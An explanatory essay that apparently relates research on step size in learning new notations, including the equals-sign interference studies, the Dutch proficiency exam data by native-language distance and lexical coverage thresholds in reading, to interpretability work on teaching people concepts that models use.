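# How far people can move at once toward an unfamiliar notation, and what this means for interfaces that teach model concepts

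## What it means to take a step toward an unfamiliar notation

A notation is a system of written or drawn symbols with rules for combining and reading them. Alphabets, musical scores, algebra and programming languages are notations. People learn a new one by building on what they already know, and a teacher has to decide how much of it to introduce at once. The same decision arises in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside AI models. A model may rely on a distinction that people have no word for. People may then have to learn a new concept, and perhaps a new symbol for it, before any explanation of the model's behaviour makes sense to them.

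*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that stays recognisable across contexts. "The colour red" fits this definition, and so does a pattern that recurs reliably inside a network but has no natural description in words. A machine concept is therefore a distinction that a model represents and uses, whether or not people have a word for it. Barez and colleagues note that most interpretability research deals with concepts people readily understand, and they describe less familiar concepts as underexplored.

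### What people represent and what machines represent

Researchers often draw two overlapping circles, H for what people represent and M for what a machine represents. Been Kim introduced this picture in *Beyond interpretability*, a 2022 talk at the ICLR machine-learning conference, in which she called for a language through which people could learn from AI. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) use the circles to distinguish what both sides know (M ∩ H), what only people know (H − M) and what only the machine knows (M − H). Their example of machine-only knowledge is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, surprising both Lee and the commentators. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) wrote that the general concept behind the move was still not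 understood.

The picture is simplified in two ways that matter for teaching. Hewitt and colleagues expect that even concepts in the overlap would, on inspection, differ between people and machines. H also varies from person to person. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) treats a person's concepts as dependent on background, expertise and possibly the task, so one person's circle can include a concept that a colleague's does not.

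The circles also don't show how far outside H a concept lies. People may be able to learn some concepts in M − H with an hour's teaching, but may never learn others. Hewitt and colleagues think people will never be able to reason over adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a model to make large errors.

### Three kinds of unfamiliarity

The easiest case to picture is a new alphabet for a language the learner already speaks, in which new symbols stand for known ideas. Martin, Durisko and colleagues (2019), in *The VWFA Is the Home of Orthographic Learning*, built such an alphabet, called HouseFont, in which 35 pictures of houses stand for the sounds of English. They taught it to twelve students who were native English speakers. In the first session, the students went through the pictures five times, hearing the sound for each, and then had to produce the sounds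 with at least 90% accuracy. Everyone passed within three attempts. The students had to memorise 35 links between pictures and sounds, but they already knew all the sounds and the words those sounds formed.

Known symbols can also take on new meanings. Children in the United States mostly see the equals sign in sums such as 3 + 4 = 7, and many conclude that it is an instruction to add up the numbers. In algebra, it means that the two sides have the same value. A child who still reads it as an instruction to add completes 8 + 4 = 5 + __ with 17, the sum of all three numbers, instead of 7. Because every symbol looks familiar, the child has no warning that the meaning of the equals sign has changed.

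For a student who has never studied calculus, the integral sign is a new symbol for a new idea. The student has to learn the symbol and the idea of an accumulated total together, and cannot use either one to learn the other. Experimenters sometimes avoid this combination. The adults in *Comparing and Validating Methods of Reading Instruction Using Behavioural and Neural Findings* learned two artificial scripts whose words had familiar meanings, partly because new meanings would have made the task harder.

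Whether a machine concept resembles the integral sign or the equals sign depends partly on whether people give it a new name or an everyday one. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of the "sentiment neuron", researchers' name for a single unit in an OpenAI network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The network's version of sentiment probably differs from the human one in systematic ways, so a reader who assumes the word has its usual meaning will misunderstand the concept.

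### Distance, stages and steps

Curriculum distance is a working term for the gap between what a learner has mastered and what the next stage requires. It is not an established measure, although educational psychologists have used similar language. The volume containing Valsiner and van der Veer's chapter *The Encoding of Distance* also describes a technique in which an expert asks questions or organises a text to leave a suitable distance between what someone knows and what they are still working to understand.

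A little set notation makes the idea more exact. Let K be everything relevant that the learner commands, and let R(S) be everything that stage S requires. The crudest possible distance is a count of what is missing:

d(K, S) = |R(S) − K|

A curriculum is a sequence of stages S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ that ends at the target. A step is a move from a stage the learner has mastered to the next one. Mastering S₁ expands K to include R(S₁), and the size of the second step depends on this larger K.

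HouseFont training followed such a path. In the first stage, students had to learn 35 links between pictures and sounds. They knew none of them beforehand, so the distance was 35. In the second stage, they read 400 short words of two to five sounds each, which added no new symbols, only the skill of joining sounds quickly. In the third, they read children's stories of increasing difficulty. The distance to the same pictures would be much greater for a learner who speaks no English, because K would not include the words. All twelve students took the same path, so the study does not show whether someone could have started with the stories.

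By this count, intermediate stages never reduce the total amount to learn. At best they spread it out, and a stage the learner later discards adds to it. Stages therefore help only if learning breaks down when too much arrives at once, or if one stage makes the next easier to learn. The count omits both effects.

That second possibility is a form of transfer, the effect of earlier knowledge on new learning. Transfer can help, but it can also cause interference, as when a learner applies an old rule where it no longer holds. A learner who knows more is therefore not always closer to the target. Nicole McNeil, a psychologist at the University of Notre Dame, reported in 2007 that seven-year-olds outperform nine-year-olds on problems that test whether children understand the two sides of an equation as equal. If arithmetic lessons are the cause, two more years of them moved the older children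 further from algebra. The difficulty of a step also depends on its direction. Someone who reads the equals sign as a statement of equality has no trouble with 3 + 4 = 7, but someone used to problems like 3 + 4 = 7 finds it hard to learn to read the sign that way.

There is no common unit for measuring the size of a step. Reading researchers can count the unknown words in a text, linguists can compare the vocabularies of two languages, and the HouseFont experiment gives a count of picture–sound links. Nobody knows how to convert 35 new letters into a number of unknown words or chess ideas, so teachers and designers cannot simply apply a safe step size from another field.

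### Why a step can fail

Some failures come from missing prerequisites. A student who has not learned which sound each house picture stands for cannot sound out a word written in those pictures, and will learn faster by going back to the sounds than by practicing the word.

A step can also overload working memory, which holds only a few items for a few seconds while a person uses them. *Understanding working memory as a facilitator of math problem‐solving* lists it among the general mental processes that researchers use to predict proficiency in mathematics. The size of an item depends on the learner. A fluent reader of English takes in "house" as a single word, while a beginner in HouseFont has to recall three sounds from three pictures and keep the first in mind while working out the last. Working memory therefore limits how much a person can take in at once, but it doesn't set a fixed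 number of new symbols per lesson, and practice at one stage can make the next step smaller.

Interference is harder to spot because the learner isn't missing any knowledge. In *Continuity in Representation Between Children and Adults*, McNeil, Rittle-Johnson and colleagues (2010) tested whether it persists in people who learned algebra years ago. They randomly assigned 184 American undergraduates to different warm-up conditions. One group solved 96 simple additions such as 8 + 4. Others mixed colours (yellow and blue make green), solved easy algebra problems with the same numbers, or had no warm-up task. Everyone then saw three equations of the form 6 + 8 + 4 = 7 + __, each for 1 or 1.5 seconds.

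| Warm-up task | Students who solved at least one equation |
|---|---|
| Additions | 24% (21 of 86) |
| Colour mixing | 46% (31 of 68) |
| None | 54% (6 of 11) |
| Easy algebra | 84% (16 of 19) |

One established theory of skill predicted the opposite result, because addition is part of solving equations and practising it should free mental effort for the rest. The students who had practised addition added up all the numbers, as children do, on about two of the three equations on average. The algebra group had worked with the same numbers, so neither tiredness nor exposure to numbers explains the difference. Two of the comparison groups were small, and the brief display made errors likely for everyone. But in a fourth experiment, with 74 other students, addition practice also hurt performance on algebra problems solved without time pressure.

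These students already knew both readings of the equals sign, and the warm-up influenced which one came to mind. For children who are still learning, the older reading can make it harder to learn from the lesson. *Noticing relevant problem features* reports earlier work by McNeil and Martha Alibali in which children with entrenched arithmetic habits were less likely to learn from direct instruction on such equations.

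Teachers respond to difficult steps with scaffolds, which are temporary help that lets learners do what they cannot yet do alone. Gradually removing this help is called fading. During HouseFont word practice, students who got stuck could listen to the sound of one picture or of the whole word. This kind of help supplies a missing prerequisite and reduces the load on memory. It is less suited to interference, because a learner who confidently applies the wrong rule has no reason to ask for help.

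### The zone of proximal development

The best-known account of how far teaching can take a learner comes from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. In *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age*, an essay from the 1930s newly translated into English in 2017, he describes two children who both score at a mental age of seven when they work alone. When an adult helps them with leading questions, examples and demonstrations, one child solves problems meant for nine-year-olds, and the other gets only as far as seven and a half. Vygotsky called the difference between what a child can do alone and with help the zone of proximal development. He concluded that good teaching works within that zone, ahead of the child's development.

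The figures in the example, two years and half a year, are years of mental age on a general test and don't measure how many symbols or rules either child could learn in a single lesson. They also depend on how much help the child gets, since a full demonstration gives more than a hint. Vygotsky did not expect a general figure, and held that each school subject has its own relation to a child's development, which changes as the child advances. Dynamic assessment, a family of tests that grew out of this work, comes closer to measurement. *Validation and normative data for a new dynamic instrument* describes a version for research use in which an examiner tests a child, teaches, and tests again. The gain is a number, but it applies only to that test and that way of teaching.

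Schut and colleagues chose chess grandmasters to learn ideas from the program AlphaZero partly because those ideas might fall within a champion's zone of proximal development. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model should estimate what its user knows and teach just beyond it. Both extend the zone beyond Vygotsky's original subject, which was children. He distinguished their learning from that of an adult learning to type, which in his view adds a skill but leaves general mental development almost unchanged. Educationists also disagree about what the zone means, and a review, *Vygotsky's, Leontiev's and Engeström's Cultural-Historical (Activity) Theories*, calls its interpretation "contestable and contradictory". For curriculum designers, the zone is sound advice to aim slightly beyond what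 the learner can do alone, but how far beyond has to be determined by experiment.

### What would count as evidence on step size

Educators have built courses on a guess about how far learners can move at once. In the programmed instruction of the mid-twentieth century, B. F. Skinner and his followers led every learner through a fixed sequence of small steps, as EdTech Books' *Programmed Instruction* recounts. Norman Crowder soon offered a version that let learners skip ahead through easy material. Experiments on whether the small steps mattered gave contradictory results.

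A fair test would bring comparable groups of learners to the same target in steps of different sizes. For instance, one group might see all 35 house pictures in a single session, while another sees seven new ones a day for five days. The groups need equal total practice time, because extra stages tend to add practice, which helps whatever the step size. Learners should take the final test without the scaffold. Comparing two step sizes is enough to show which works better, but finding the size at which learning starts to fail requires testing a wider range.

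The test also has to include material that the learners never practised. Vygotsky cites an experiment by Woodworth and Thorndike in which adults who had learned to judge short lines could not judge long ones. Training on a script can transfer better. In *Mapping visual symbols onto spoken language along the ventral visual stream*, 24 adults spent nine days learning words in two invented scripts. They then gave the right meaning for 92% of the trained words and correctly pronounced 79% of words they had never seen, which they could not have done by memorising whole words. They were slower on the unseen words, though, at 2.7 seconds each against 1.7, and a test that recorded only accuracy would have missed much of that difference.

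Finally, some of the testing has to come weeks or months later, because small steps may make lessons go smoothly but teach little that lasts, and large ones may do the reverse. The undergraduates who solved 96 additions had known algebra for years, yet that short return to arithmetic was enough to bring back their old reading of the equals sign. The delayed test should therefore also check whether learners who seem to have mastered a new notation can still use it right after working in the old one.

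## How distance from the native language affects adults learning Dutch

A German learning Dutch already knows much of its vocabulary and grammar in a slightly different form, while a Korean has to learn nearly all of it. Researchers cannot assign native languages at random, but in the Netherlands they can compare tens of thousands of immigrants who took the same state exam in Dutch.

*Big data suggest strong constraints of linguistic similarity on adult language learning* (Schepens, van Hout and Jaeger, 2020) analysed the speaking scores of 48,219 adults with 62 native languages. Thirty-three of these languages are Indo-European, like Dutch. The others come from eleven more families and include Arabic, Turkish, Somali, Vietnamese and Korean.

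Dutch universities require the exam for admission, and the pass level is upper-intermediate. In the speaking part, which lasts about half an hour, candidates record answers to about 14 tasks, such as telling friends which of two advertised houses they like better. Trained examiners rate the answers. Content counts for about 30% of the score, grammar for 28%, vocabulary for 18% and pronunciation for 12%. The exam board rescales the results so that easier and harder versions are comparable, and the pass mark is 500.

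The average score was 518, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a score from the average) of 38 points. German speakers averaged 554.8 and Somali speakers 482.5, a gap of nearly two standard deviations. Only about one Arabic speaker in twenty scored higher than the median German speaker.

### Three measures of distance

The researchers measured distance in words, in grammar and in sounds, each with its own unit.

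Lexical distance reflects how many basic words have changed since two languages separated. *Bridging Linguistic Gaps* (Schepens, 2015), the doctoral thesis behind the later studies, describes the calculation. Experts take a list of 200 basic meanings and decide, for each one, which languages use words that descend from the same ancestral word. A computer program then builds a family tree with longer branches where more words changed, and the distance between two languages is the length of the path that joins them. With invented numbers, if the branches from their common ancestor to Dutch and German have lengths 0.05 and 0.06, the two languages are 0.11 apart. The path from Dutch to Russian runs through a much older ancestor and might have length 0.70.

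The tree covers only Indo-European languages. For all others, the researchers used the largest distance they found within the family, so Turkish, Korean and Vietnamese count as equally far from Dutch.

Morphological distance is about how words change form, as when English adds "-ed" for the past tense. Schepens took 28 such features from an atlas of the world's grammars, with the variants of each ranked from simple to complex. A feature adds to the distance only if Dutch is more complex on it than the native language. Its weight is the correlation, across languages, between that feature and speaking scores. Vietnamese verbs do not change with their subject, which adds 0.68, and have no past-tense form, which adds 0.43. In total, twelve such features add 4.289. The atlas covers 15 of the relevant features for Vietnamese, so the distance from Vietnamese to Dutch is 4.289 / 15 = 0.286. The weights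 come from the same exam that the measure then helps to predict, so part of its success at prediction is due to how the weights were chosen.

For sounds, the simplest measure counts the Dutch sounds that the native language lacks, just as the previous section's simple measure counted missing items. English lacks 19, Korean 22 and Arabic 24. A finer measure breaks each sound into features of articulation, such as rounding the lips. For every new Dutch sound, the researchers looked for the native sound that needs the fewest extra features and counted those features. Someone whose language has the short vowel /ɑ/ but not the long /aː/ must add one feature, length. The Dutch "p" adds no features for an English speaker, because the nearest English sound already has them all. In total, English speakers must add 11 features and Korean speakers 22. Korean speakers are therefore twice as far from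 Dutch as English speakers when measured by features, though only slightly farther when measured by sounds.

The number of new features predicted speaking scores better than the number of new sounds did, with correlations of −0.47 and −0.36. The number of sounds added nothing reliable once the model included features. Hungarian lacks 13 Dutch sounds, for example, but its speakers need only six new features. The same number of new sounds may therefore be a small step or a large one, depending on how closely they resemble sounds the learner can already make.

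Both the sound and the grammar data suggest that learners are held back by features of Dutch that their native language lacks, and very little by native features they no longer need. Sounds that the native language has and Dutch lacks had no reliable effect on scores. In the thesis, grammatical complexity that learners could leave behind did not improve the prediction once Schepens had accounted for the complexity they had to add.

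Similarity to the native language can still interfere with learning in particular cases. Schepens and colleagues (2020) cite an experiment in which experienced English-speaking learners of French accurately pronounced the vowel in "tu", which English lacks. They did worse on the French /u/, which is similar but not identical to an English vowel. Similarity can make one sound harder to learn while making the language as a whole easier, and exam scores measure only the overall result.

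### Separating language from schooling, age and length of stay

The raw gap between German and Somali speakers partly reflects other differences, including schooling. To separate them, the researchers used a multilevel model, which treats each candidate as an individual who also belongs to groups. In simplified form:

score = overall average + personal background + native language + country of birth + individual remainder

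Personal background covers sex, age on arrival, length of stay in the Netherlands and years of education. The model also includes the rate of secondary-school enrolment in the country of birth. The native-language term is the number of points the model adds or subtracts for everyone with the same native language, and the country term does the same for everyone born in the same country. The 2020 model also has terms for the other language a candidate speaks best and for the combination of that language with the native language.

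The model can separate the effects of language and country only because some languages are spoken in several countries and some countries have speakers of several languages. In one of the thesis's samples, 2,063 Persian speakers came from Iran and 1,252 from Afghanistan, and 91 Kurdish speakers were also born in Iran. The model attributes similar scores among Persian speakers from both countries to their language, and similar scores among Persian and Kurdish speakers from Iran to the country. This comparison offers little help for Japanese, which few people outside Japan speak natively.

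After these adjustments, native language was associated with a typical difference of about 12 points, and country of birth with 7. The researchers then added the distance measures to see how much of the variation between native languages these measures explained.

| Distance included in the model | Variation between native languages explained |
|---|---|
| Lexical | 70% |
| Phonological (new features) | 44% |
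| Morphological | 31% |
| All three | 80% |

The separate figures add up to far more than 80% because the measures overlap. A language with many words related to Dutch usually has similar grammar and sounds too. Lexical distance also reflects more than vocabulary, because every language outside the Indo-European family gets the same maximum value. The measure therefore includes the effects of anything else that sets those languages apart from Dutch, such as word order. The evidence that sounds have an independent effect is weaker. Adding phonological distance to a model that already contained the other two measures improved it only marginally, and the improvement just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

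### Why the percentages differ

Most of the variation in scores is among people who share a native language. The full 2020 model explains 32% of the variation between individuals, and 23% when native language is left out, so native language accounts for at least 9%. A model that contains only native language explains 22%, which is the upper limit because it includes the effects of everything that goes with the language, such as the quality of schools where people speak it. The full model leaves 68% of the variation unexplained, and the researchers had no measures of motivation or talent for languages.

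Linguistic distance can explain only the differences in scores between native-language groups. In a thesis chapter on 33,066 speakers of 35 Indo-European languages, Schepens estimated that these differences made up 10.6% of the variation in scores. Personal background and schooling explained about a quarter of the differences between groups, and adding lexical distance raised the explained share to 75.1%. The explained differences therefore amount to about 8% of the total variation between individuals (75.1% of 10.6%).

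The same distinction applies to a figure in *L1 and L2 Distance Effects in Learning L3 Dutch* (2016), which reports that lexical and morphological distance from the native language explained 47.7% of "the variation in proficiency scores". If native language as a whole accounts for at most 22% of the variation between individuals, two of its properties cannot account for 47.7%, so the figure almost certainly refers to variation between languages. Applying it to individuals would greatly overstate the effect of distance.

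Teachers can use linguistic distance to predict quite well how the average Korean speaker will compare with the average Swedish speaker, but it is a poor guide to how a particular Korean speaker will do.

### A second language on the way to Dutch

More than four in five candidates spoke another language besides Dutch and their native one. The exam questionnaire asked which such language they knew best, so researchers could test whether an intermediate language shortens the distance to Dutch. It appears to do so. In the 2016 paper, larger distances between this second language and Dutch went with lower scores, and its lexical and morphological distance from Dutch explained 32.4% of the variation among multilingual candidates. A Turkish speaker who knows English would then have less distance to cover than one whose other language is Arabic.

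A second language has a much smaller effect than the native language. In the 2020 model, the typical difference associated with the second language was about 4 points, against 12 for the native language. The 32.4% is therefore probably a share of a much smaller quantity, and adding it to the 47.7% would make no sense. When Schepens and colleagues (2020) counted second languages as part of a candidate's background, the share of individual variation tied to language rose only from 9–22% to 11–25%.

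These results suggest that knowledge of an intermediate language transfers to Dutch, but they do not show that learning one first is worthwhile. Learning English well takes years, which someone who wanted only Dutch could have spent on Dutch. Candidates also were not assigned their second languages, so those who speak English may have had better schools or may be good at languages. In the thesis's Indo-European sample, candidates with an additional language scored about 7 points higher after adjustment for years of education, whichever language it was. That advantage may come partly from practice at learning languages and partly from other differences between people who learn several languages and people who don't.

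### Age makes the same distance harder

Schepens, van Hout and van der Slik (2022), in *Linguistic dissimilarity increases age-related decline in adult language learning*, asked whether distance matters more for older learners. They used exam results from 1995 to 2017 for about 56,000 speakers of 50 native languages who had moved to the Netherlands between the ages of 18 and 50. Few people learn Dutch at school abroad, so age on arrival is a reasonable stand-in for the age at which these learners began.

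The researchers built separate models for speaking, writing, listening and reading. Each model included age and the three distances, with squared and cubed age terms to allow for a curved relationship. Each also included terms that multiply age by distance, to test whether an additional year of age lowers proficiency more when the native language is further from Dutch.

Scores in all four skills generally peaked among people who had arrived before the age of 30 and fell with later arrival, most steeply in speaking. The decline was modest for speakers of German and other Germanic languages, and stronger for speakers of other Indo-European languages and of languages outside the family. The same measured distance can therefore be considerably harder to cover for someone who arrives at 45 than for someone who arrives at 25.

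The researchers suggest that older learners can make up for declining memory and speed by relying on what they know, and that a similar native language gives them more to rely on. The data fit this explanation but cannot confirm it, because the study compared people who arrived at different ages and did not follow the same people as they aged. People who had lived in the Netherlands longer scored higher if they had arrived young, but lower if they had arrived later. The researchers think the later arrivals' progress had stalled, but the quickest of them may also have taken the exam soon after arriving, which would leave slower learners among the long-term residents.

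### Is there a distance at which learning fails?

None of these studies found a sudden drop in scores, but the 2020 analysis could not have detected one because its model assumed a straight line. In that analysis, speaking scores fell by an average of 1.54 points for each new sound. The languages ranged from 13 to 27 new sounds, so the whole range corresponds to about 22 points, or a little over half a standard deviation.

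The models in Schepens and colleagues (2022) fitted the data better when they allowed for curves. The researchers infer that the benefit of similarity may rise steeply for the languages closest to Dutch. They also tentatively suggest that there may be "critical limits" beyond which the native language no longer helps. Past such a limit, people could still learn Dutch, but they would have nothing useful left to transfer, so greater distance would not make it any harder to learn.

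Even the plateau is uncertain, partly because of how the researchers measured distance. Lexical distance cannot distinguish between Turkish and Korean, so its curve stops at the edge of the Indo-European family. Within that family, the other Germanic languages are, on average, only 16% as far from Dutch as the remaining languages, with little in between. Schepens noticed that average scores change more gradually from language to language than this measure does, so some of the bend in the curve may come from the measure. But the sound measure, which spreads languages more evenly, also showed some curvature in speaking and writing. Reading researchers have looked for a threshold more directly, because they can count the unknown words in a text.

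Many speakers of distant languages do learn Dutch. The Somali average was 17.5 points below the pass mark, less than half of the standard deviation for all candidates, so a good number of Somali speakers probably passed the speaking test. However, people who found Dutch too hard may never have registered, because the exam attracts adults who are heading for higher education or skilled work and think they have a chance of passing. If distance makes more people give up, the speakers of distant languages who remain will be unusually able or persistent, and their scores will understate the effect of distance. There could even be a distance at which learners fail that doesn't appear in the data.

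Selection can also exaggerate the effect of distance. Many German candidates came to the Netherlands for university, and Schepens acknowledges that strong incentives may have raised their scores. This does not explain the whole effect, because the 2022 results stayed much the same when the researchers left out German speakers. Other differences between groups, such as attitudes to speaking with an accent, may also vary with distance, and a correlational study cannot rule them all out.

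### Years of study in one score

The exam measures how much Dutch people have learned by the day they take it. Candidates in the 2022 study had lived in the Netherlands for an average of 3.9 years. The models did not include their hours of study, which probably varied a great deal. Schepens mentions a four-week intensive course at Radboud University in Nijmegen that prepares German speakers with minimal Dutch for this exam. Learners whose native language is further from Dutch can make up some of the distance by studying longer before they register. The 72-point gap between German and Somali speakers is what remained after candidates had studied for as long as they could or would.

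Comparing learners after the same amount of study avoids this problem. The thesis describes such a comparison by the Foreign Service Institute, which trains American diplomats. The institute recorded how well English speakers had learned various foreign languages after 24 weeks of classes, and the results correlated strongly with linguistic distance. However, students may have been more motivated to learn some languages than others, and each result still reflects the combined effect of 24 weeks of lessons. Neither the institute nor the Dutch researchers varied how much learners met at once, so we can't tell whether a course that divided the same distance into smaller steps would have produced better or worse results.

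## How many unknown words a reader can handle

The best-known advice on how difficult language input should be comes from the linguist Stephen Krashen, who argued in the 1980s that people acquire a language by understanding speech and writing just beyond their present level. He called this "i + 1", where i is the learner's level and 1 is the next stage. Critics objected that nobody can measure either part. Krashen offered no test for i and no unit for the 1, so a teacher cannot check whether a text is at i + 1 or far above it. If the text's level is instead inferred from whether learners make progress, no result could count against the theory.

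Reading researchers measure how familiar a text's words are by lexical coverage, which is the percentage of running words that the reader knows. A word that occurs five times counts as five running words. Someone who knows 950 of the words in a 1,000-word text has 95% coverage. Experimenters can change coverage by rewriting a text and then give different versions to similar readers, whereas they cannot change the distance between a person's native language and Dutch.

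### The experiment behind the 98% figure

Hu and Nation (2000), in *Unknown vocabulary density and reading comprehension*, tested 66 non-native English speakers on a pre-university course in New Zealand. Each student read one of four versions of a story of just over 600 words. The researchers replaced the story's rarest words with invented ones, which no reader could know, and kept the remaining words within the 2,000 most common in English. One version had an invented word in every five, another in every ten, a third in every twenty, and the fourth had none. Each version was read by 16 or 17 students.

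The students then answered 14 multiple-choice questions and took a written recall test, with prompts, scored out of 124. Hu and Nation counted comprehension as adequate if a student got at least 12 questions right on the first test and at least 70 points on the second. Most of the results below come from *The Percentage of Words Known in a Text and Reading Comprehension* (Schmitt, Jiang and Grabe, 2011). The second column assumes 14 words per line.

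| Coverage | Unknown words per line | Average, multiple choice | Average, recall | Readers with adequate comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.8 | 6.06 | 24.60 | None |
| 90% | 1.4 | 9.50 | 51.31 | 3 of 16 |
| 95% | 0.7 | 10.18 | 61.00 | 6 or 7 of 17, depending on the test |
| 100% | 0 | 12.24 | 77.17 | 15 of 17 (multiple choice), 10 of 17 (recall) |

The line length comes from Webb's *Research Investigating Lexical Coverage and Lexical Profiling*, which also assumes 400 words to a page. At 95% coverage, a reader meets about two unknown words in every three lines, or 20 on a page. At 98%, there is one in every three and a half lines, or eight on a page. Webb has found that trainee teachers often expect 80% to be enough, which would mean nearly three unknown words in every line.

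Nobody in the experiment read a version with 98% coverage. Nation (2006), in *How Large a Vocabulary Is Needed For Reading and Listening?*, explains that the figure came from a regression model, an equation fitted to the scores, which the researchers used to calculate the coverage most learners would need. The four group averages are enough for a rough version of this calculation. The straight line that best fits the recall averages is

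recall score = 2.57 × coverage − 181

and it reaches the pass mark of 70 at a coverage of 97.7%. The same method puts the pass mark for the multiple-choice test at 99.7%. At those points an average reader only just passes, and many others fail. Even with no invented words in the story, seven of the 17 students missed the mark for recall.

The result agreed with an old rule of thumb. In 1926, the teacher Michael West recommended no more than one unknown word in fifty, according to *Understanding the role of text length, sample size and vocabulary size*.

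Stoeckel, Nicklin and colleagues (2025), in *A replication of Hu and Nation's (2002) coverage-comprehension study*, point to a weakness in the design. To take part, students needed to score only 83% on a test of the second thousand most common English words and 61% on the third thousand, so some probably did not know all the real words left in the story. If so, readers of the "95%" version knew less than 95% of it, and people may manage with lower coverage than the study suggests.

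Raising coverage by a few percentage points requires learning many more words, because the words still missing are rare. Laufer and Ravenhorst-Kalovski (2010), in *Lexical threshold revisited*, estimated that 95% coverage requires 4,000 to 5,000 word families and 98% requires 8,000, a difference of at least 3,000. A word family groups related forms such as "inform", "informed" and "information".

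### Larger studies and replications

Schmitt and colleagues left their texts unchanged and measured which words each reader knew. Their 661 participants, learners of English in eight countries, first ticked the words they knew on a list containing 120 words from two articles and 30 invented words. The researchers excluded anyone who ticked more than three of the invented words. The participants then read both articles, one about climate change and one about the effects of exercise on mice, and took a 30-question test on each.

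Average scores rose from 50.5% at 90% coverage to 75.3% at 100%, or about 2.5 points for each additional percentage point of coverage. Comprehension did not suddenly improve at any point. Scores also varied widely among readers with the same coverage. One reader with 90% coverage got 26 of the 30 questions right, while another with 100% got 7. Native speakers who knew every word averaged 78%, so many of the learners' mistakes probably had little to do with their English.

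This study covers far more readers than Hu and Nation's but has less control over how they differ. People who know more words usually also have better grammar and more reading practice, and the steady rise in scores includes the effects of these advantages. The study also had too few usable results to examine coverage below 90%, so there could still be a threshold in that range.

Kremmel, Indrarathne and colleagues (2023), in *Unknown Vocabulary Density and Reading Comprehension*, repeated the original experiment with 104 Sri Lankan adults outside universities. They added a version with 98% coverage and a second, factual text, and could not fully replicate the original results. According to the summary in Webb, Pellicer-Sánchez and Wang (2025), *Lexical Coverage and Reading Comprehension Revisited*, scores tended to rise with coverage from 90% upwards, but few differences between versions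 were statistically significant, and which ones were significant depended on the text and the type of question. On the story, multiple-choice scores differed significantly only between the 80% and 90% versions, while scores for short written answers differed significantly only between the 98% and 100% versions. On the factual text, readers of the 98% version did better than readers of the 95% version, and there were signs that they even did better than readers of the version with no invented words.

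That last result is hard to explain as an effect of vocabulary and probably reflects chance differences between small groups. With 104 people and five levels of coverage, each version of a text had at most about 21 readers. A real difference of a few points can easily go undetected in groups this small, so the replication is better evidence that the 98% figure is imprecise than that coverage doesn't matter.

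### How a pass mark creates a threshold

A steady rise in average scores can look like a threshold when researchers count how many readers pass. Schmitt and colleagues' results roughly follow the line

average score (%) = 50 + 2.5 × (coverage − 90)

If individual scores are spread evenly around the average, half the readers pass at the coverage where this line meets the pass mark. That is 94% coverage for a pass mark of 60%, and 98% for a pass mark of 70%. The apparent threshold therefore changes with the pass mark, even though the relation between vocabulary and comprehension stays the same.

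The two most widely cited coverage thresholds, 95% and 98%, come from studies that used different pass marks. In 1989, Batia Laufer found that 95% coverage best separated learners who scored at least 55% on a reading test from those who didn't. She chose 55% because it was the lowest passing grade at the University of Haifa. Hu and Nation required 12 correct answers out of 14, or 86%, and arrived at 98% coverage. The studies also used different texts and methods, so the pass marks may not explain the whole gap.

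Webb and colleagues tested the effect of the pass mark directly. They randomly assigned 94 postgraduates at a British university, most of them native speakers of Chinese, to versions of Hu and Nation's story, and gave them the original multiple-choice test. The table shows how many readers of each version reached each of three pass marks.

| Pass mark | 90% coverage | 95% coverage | 98% coverage | 100% coverage |
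|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 19 of 22 | 21 of 22 | 25 of 28 | 21 of 22 |
| 70% | 13 of 22 | 18 of 22 | 23 of 28 | 21 of 22 |
| 85% | 5 of 22 | 6 of 22 | 17 of 28 | 20 of 22 |

With the lowest mark, 90% coverage looks sufficient. With the middle mark, the threshold seems to fall between 90% and 95%, and with the highest, between 95% and 98%. The average scores behind all three rows rose gradually, from 9.7 out of 14 at 90% coverage to 10.3, 11.4 and 12.6.

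A teacher may have good reason to choose a high mark, for instance if students must follow safety instructions, but the resulting coverage requirement applies only to that purpose and test. Coverage is also a weak predictor of an individual student's score. It explained only 11% of the variation in scores among readers of the three versions with invented words.

### Guessing from context

Readers can work out some unknown words as they read. In a small study published in 2020, Laufer asked readers of the same story to guess the meanings of the invented words. According to Webb, they guessed 52% correctly at 90% coverage, 80% at 95% and 82% at 98%. Counting the correctly guessed words as known raises coverage to about 95%, 99% and 99.6%. Comprehension was almost the same in all three groups, at 81% or 82%.

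When a text has many unknown words, each one leaves a gap and also removes a clue to the others. At 90% coverage, Laufer's readers had more words to guess and were less likely to guess each one correctly.

These comprehension tests don't measure how much vocabulary people learn. A text with no unknown words is the easiest to understand, but readers learn no new words from it. When Webb reviewed the field, no one had yet examined how many words readers pick up at different levels of coverage.

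### Texts in two languages

A complete beginner in German knows almost none of the words on a German page, so reading it offers little help. A mixed-language text begins with the reader's native language and replaces a few words at a time. In "The Nile is a Fluss in Africa", an English speaker can guess that "Fluss" means "river". The English words give the reader enough context to guess, and a teacher can gradually replace more of them.

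The difficulty is choosing words that the reader can guess. *Simple Construction of Mixed-Language Texts for Vocabulary Learning* (Renduchintala, Koehn and Eisner, 2019) describes a program that makes this choice without data from real learners. It uses a simulated student, a language model trained on English Wikipedia articles to predict a missing word from the words on both sides.

The model represents each word as a list of 300 numbers, and words used in similar ways have similar lists. A new foreign word starts with tiny random numbers that carry no meaning. After each mixed sentence, the program adjusts the numbers for the foreign words in it. In simplified form, it looks for the values F that maximise

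fit(F) − λ‖F − F_prev‖²

The first term measures how well the model can predict each word in the sentence from the others. The second penalises large changes from the earlier values, F_prev, so that a single sentence cannot settle what a word means. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. After several sentences about rivers, the numbers for "Fluss" should resemble those for "river".

To test the simulated student, the program ranks all English words by their similarity to each foreign word. If the correct translation is in position r, the foreign word scores 1/r, or 0 if r exceeds a chosen limit. The student's score is the average across the foreign words. For example, if the limit is 4 and the correct translations of three foreign words rank first, second and ninth, the student's score is (1 + 1/2 + 0) / 3 = 0.5.

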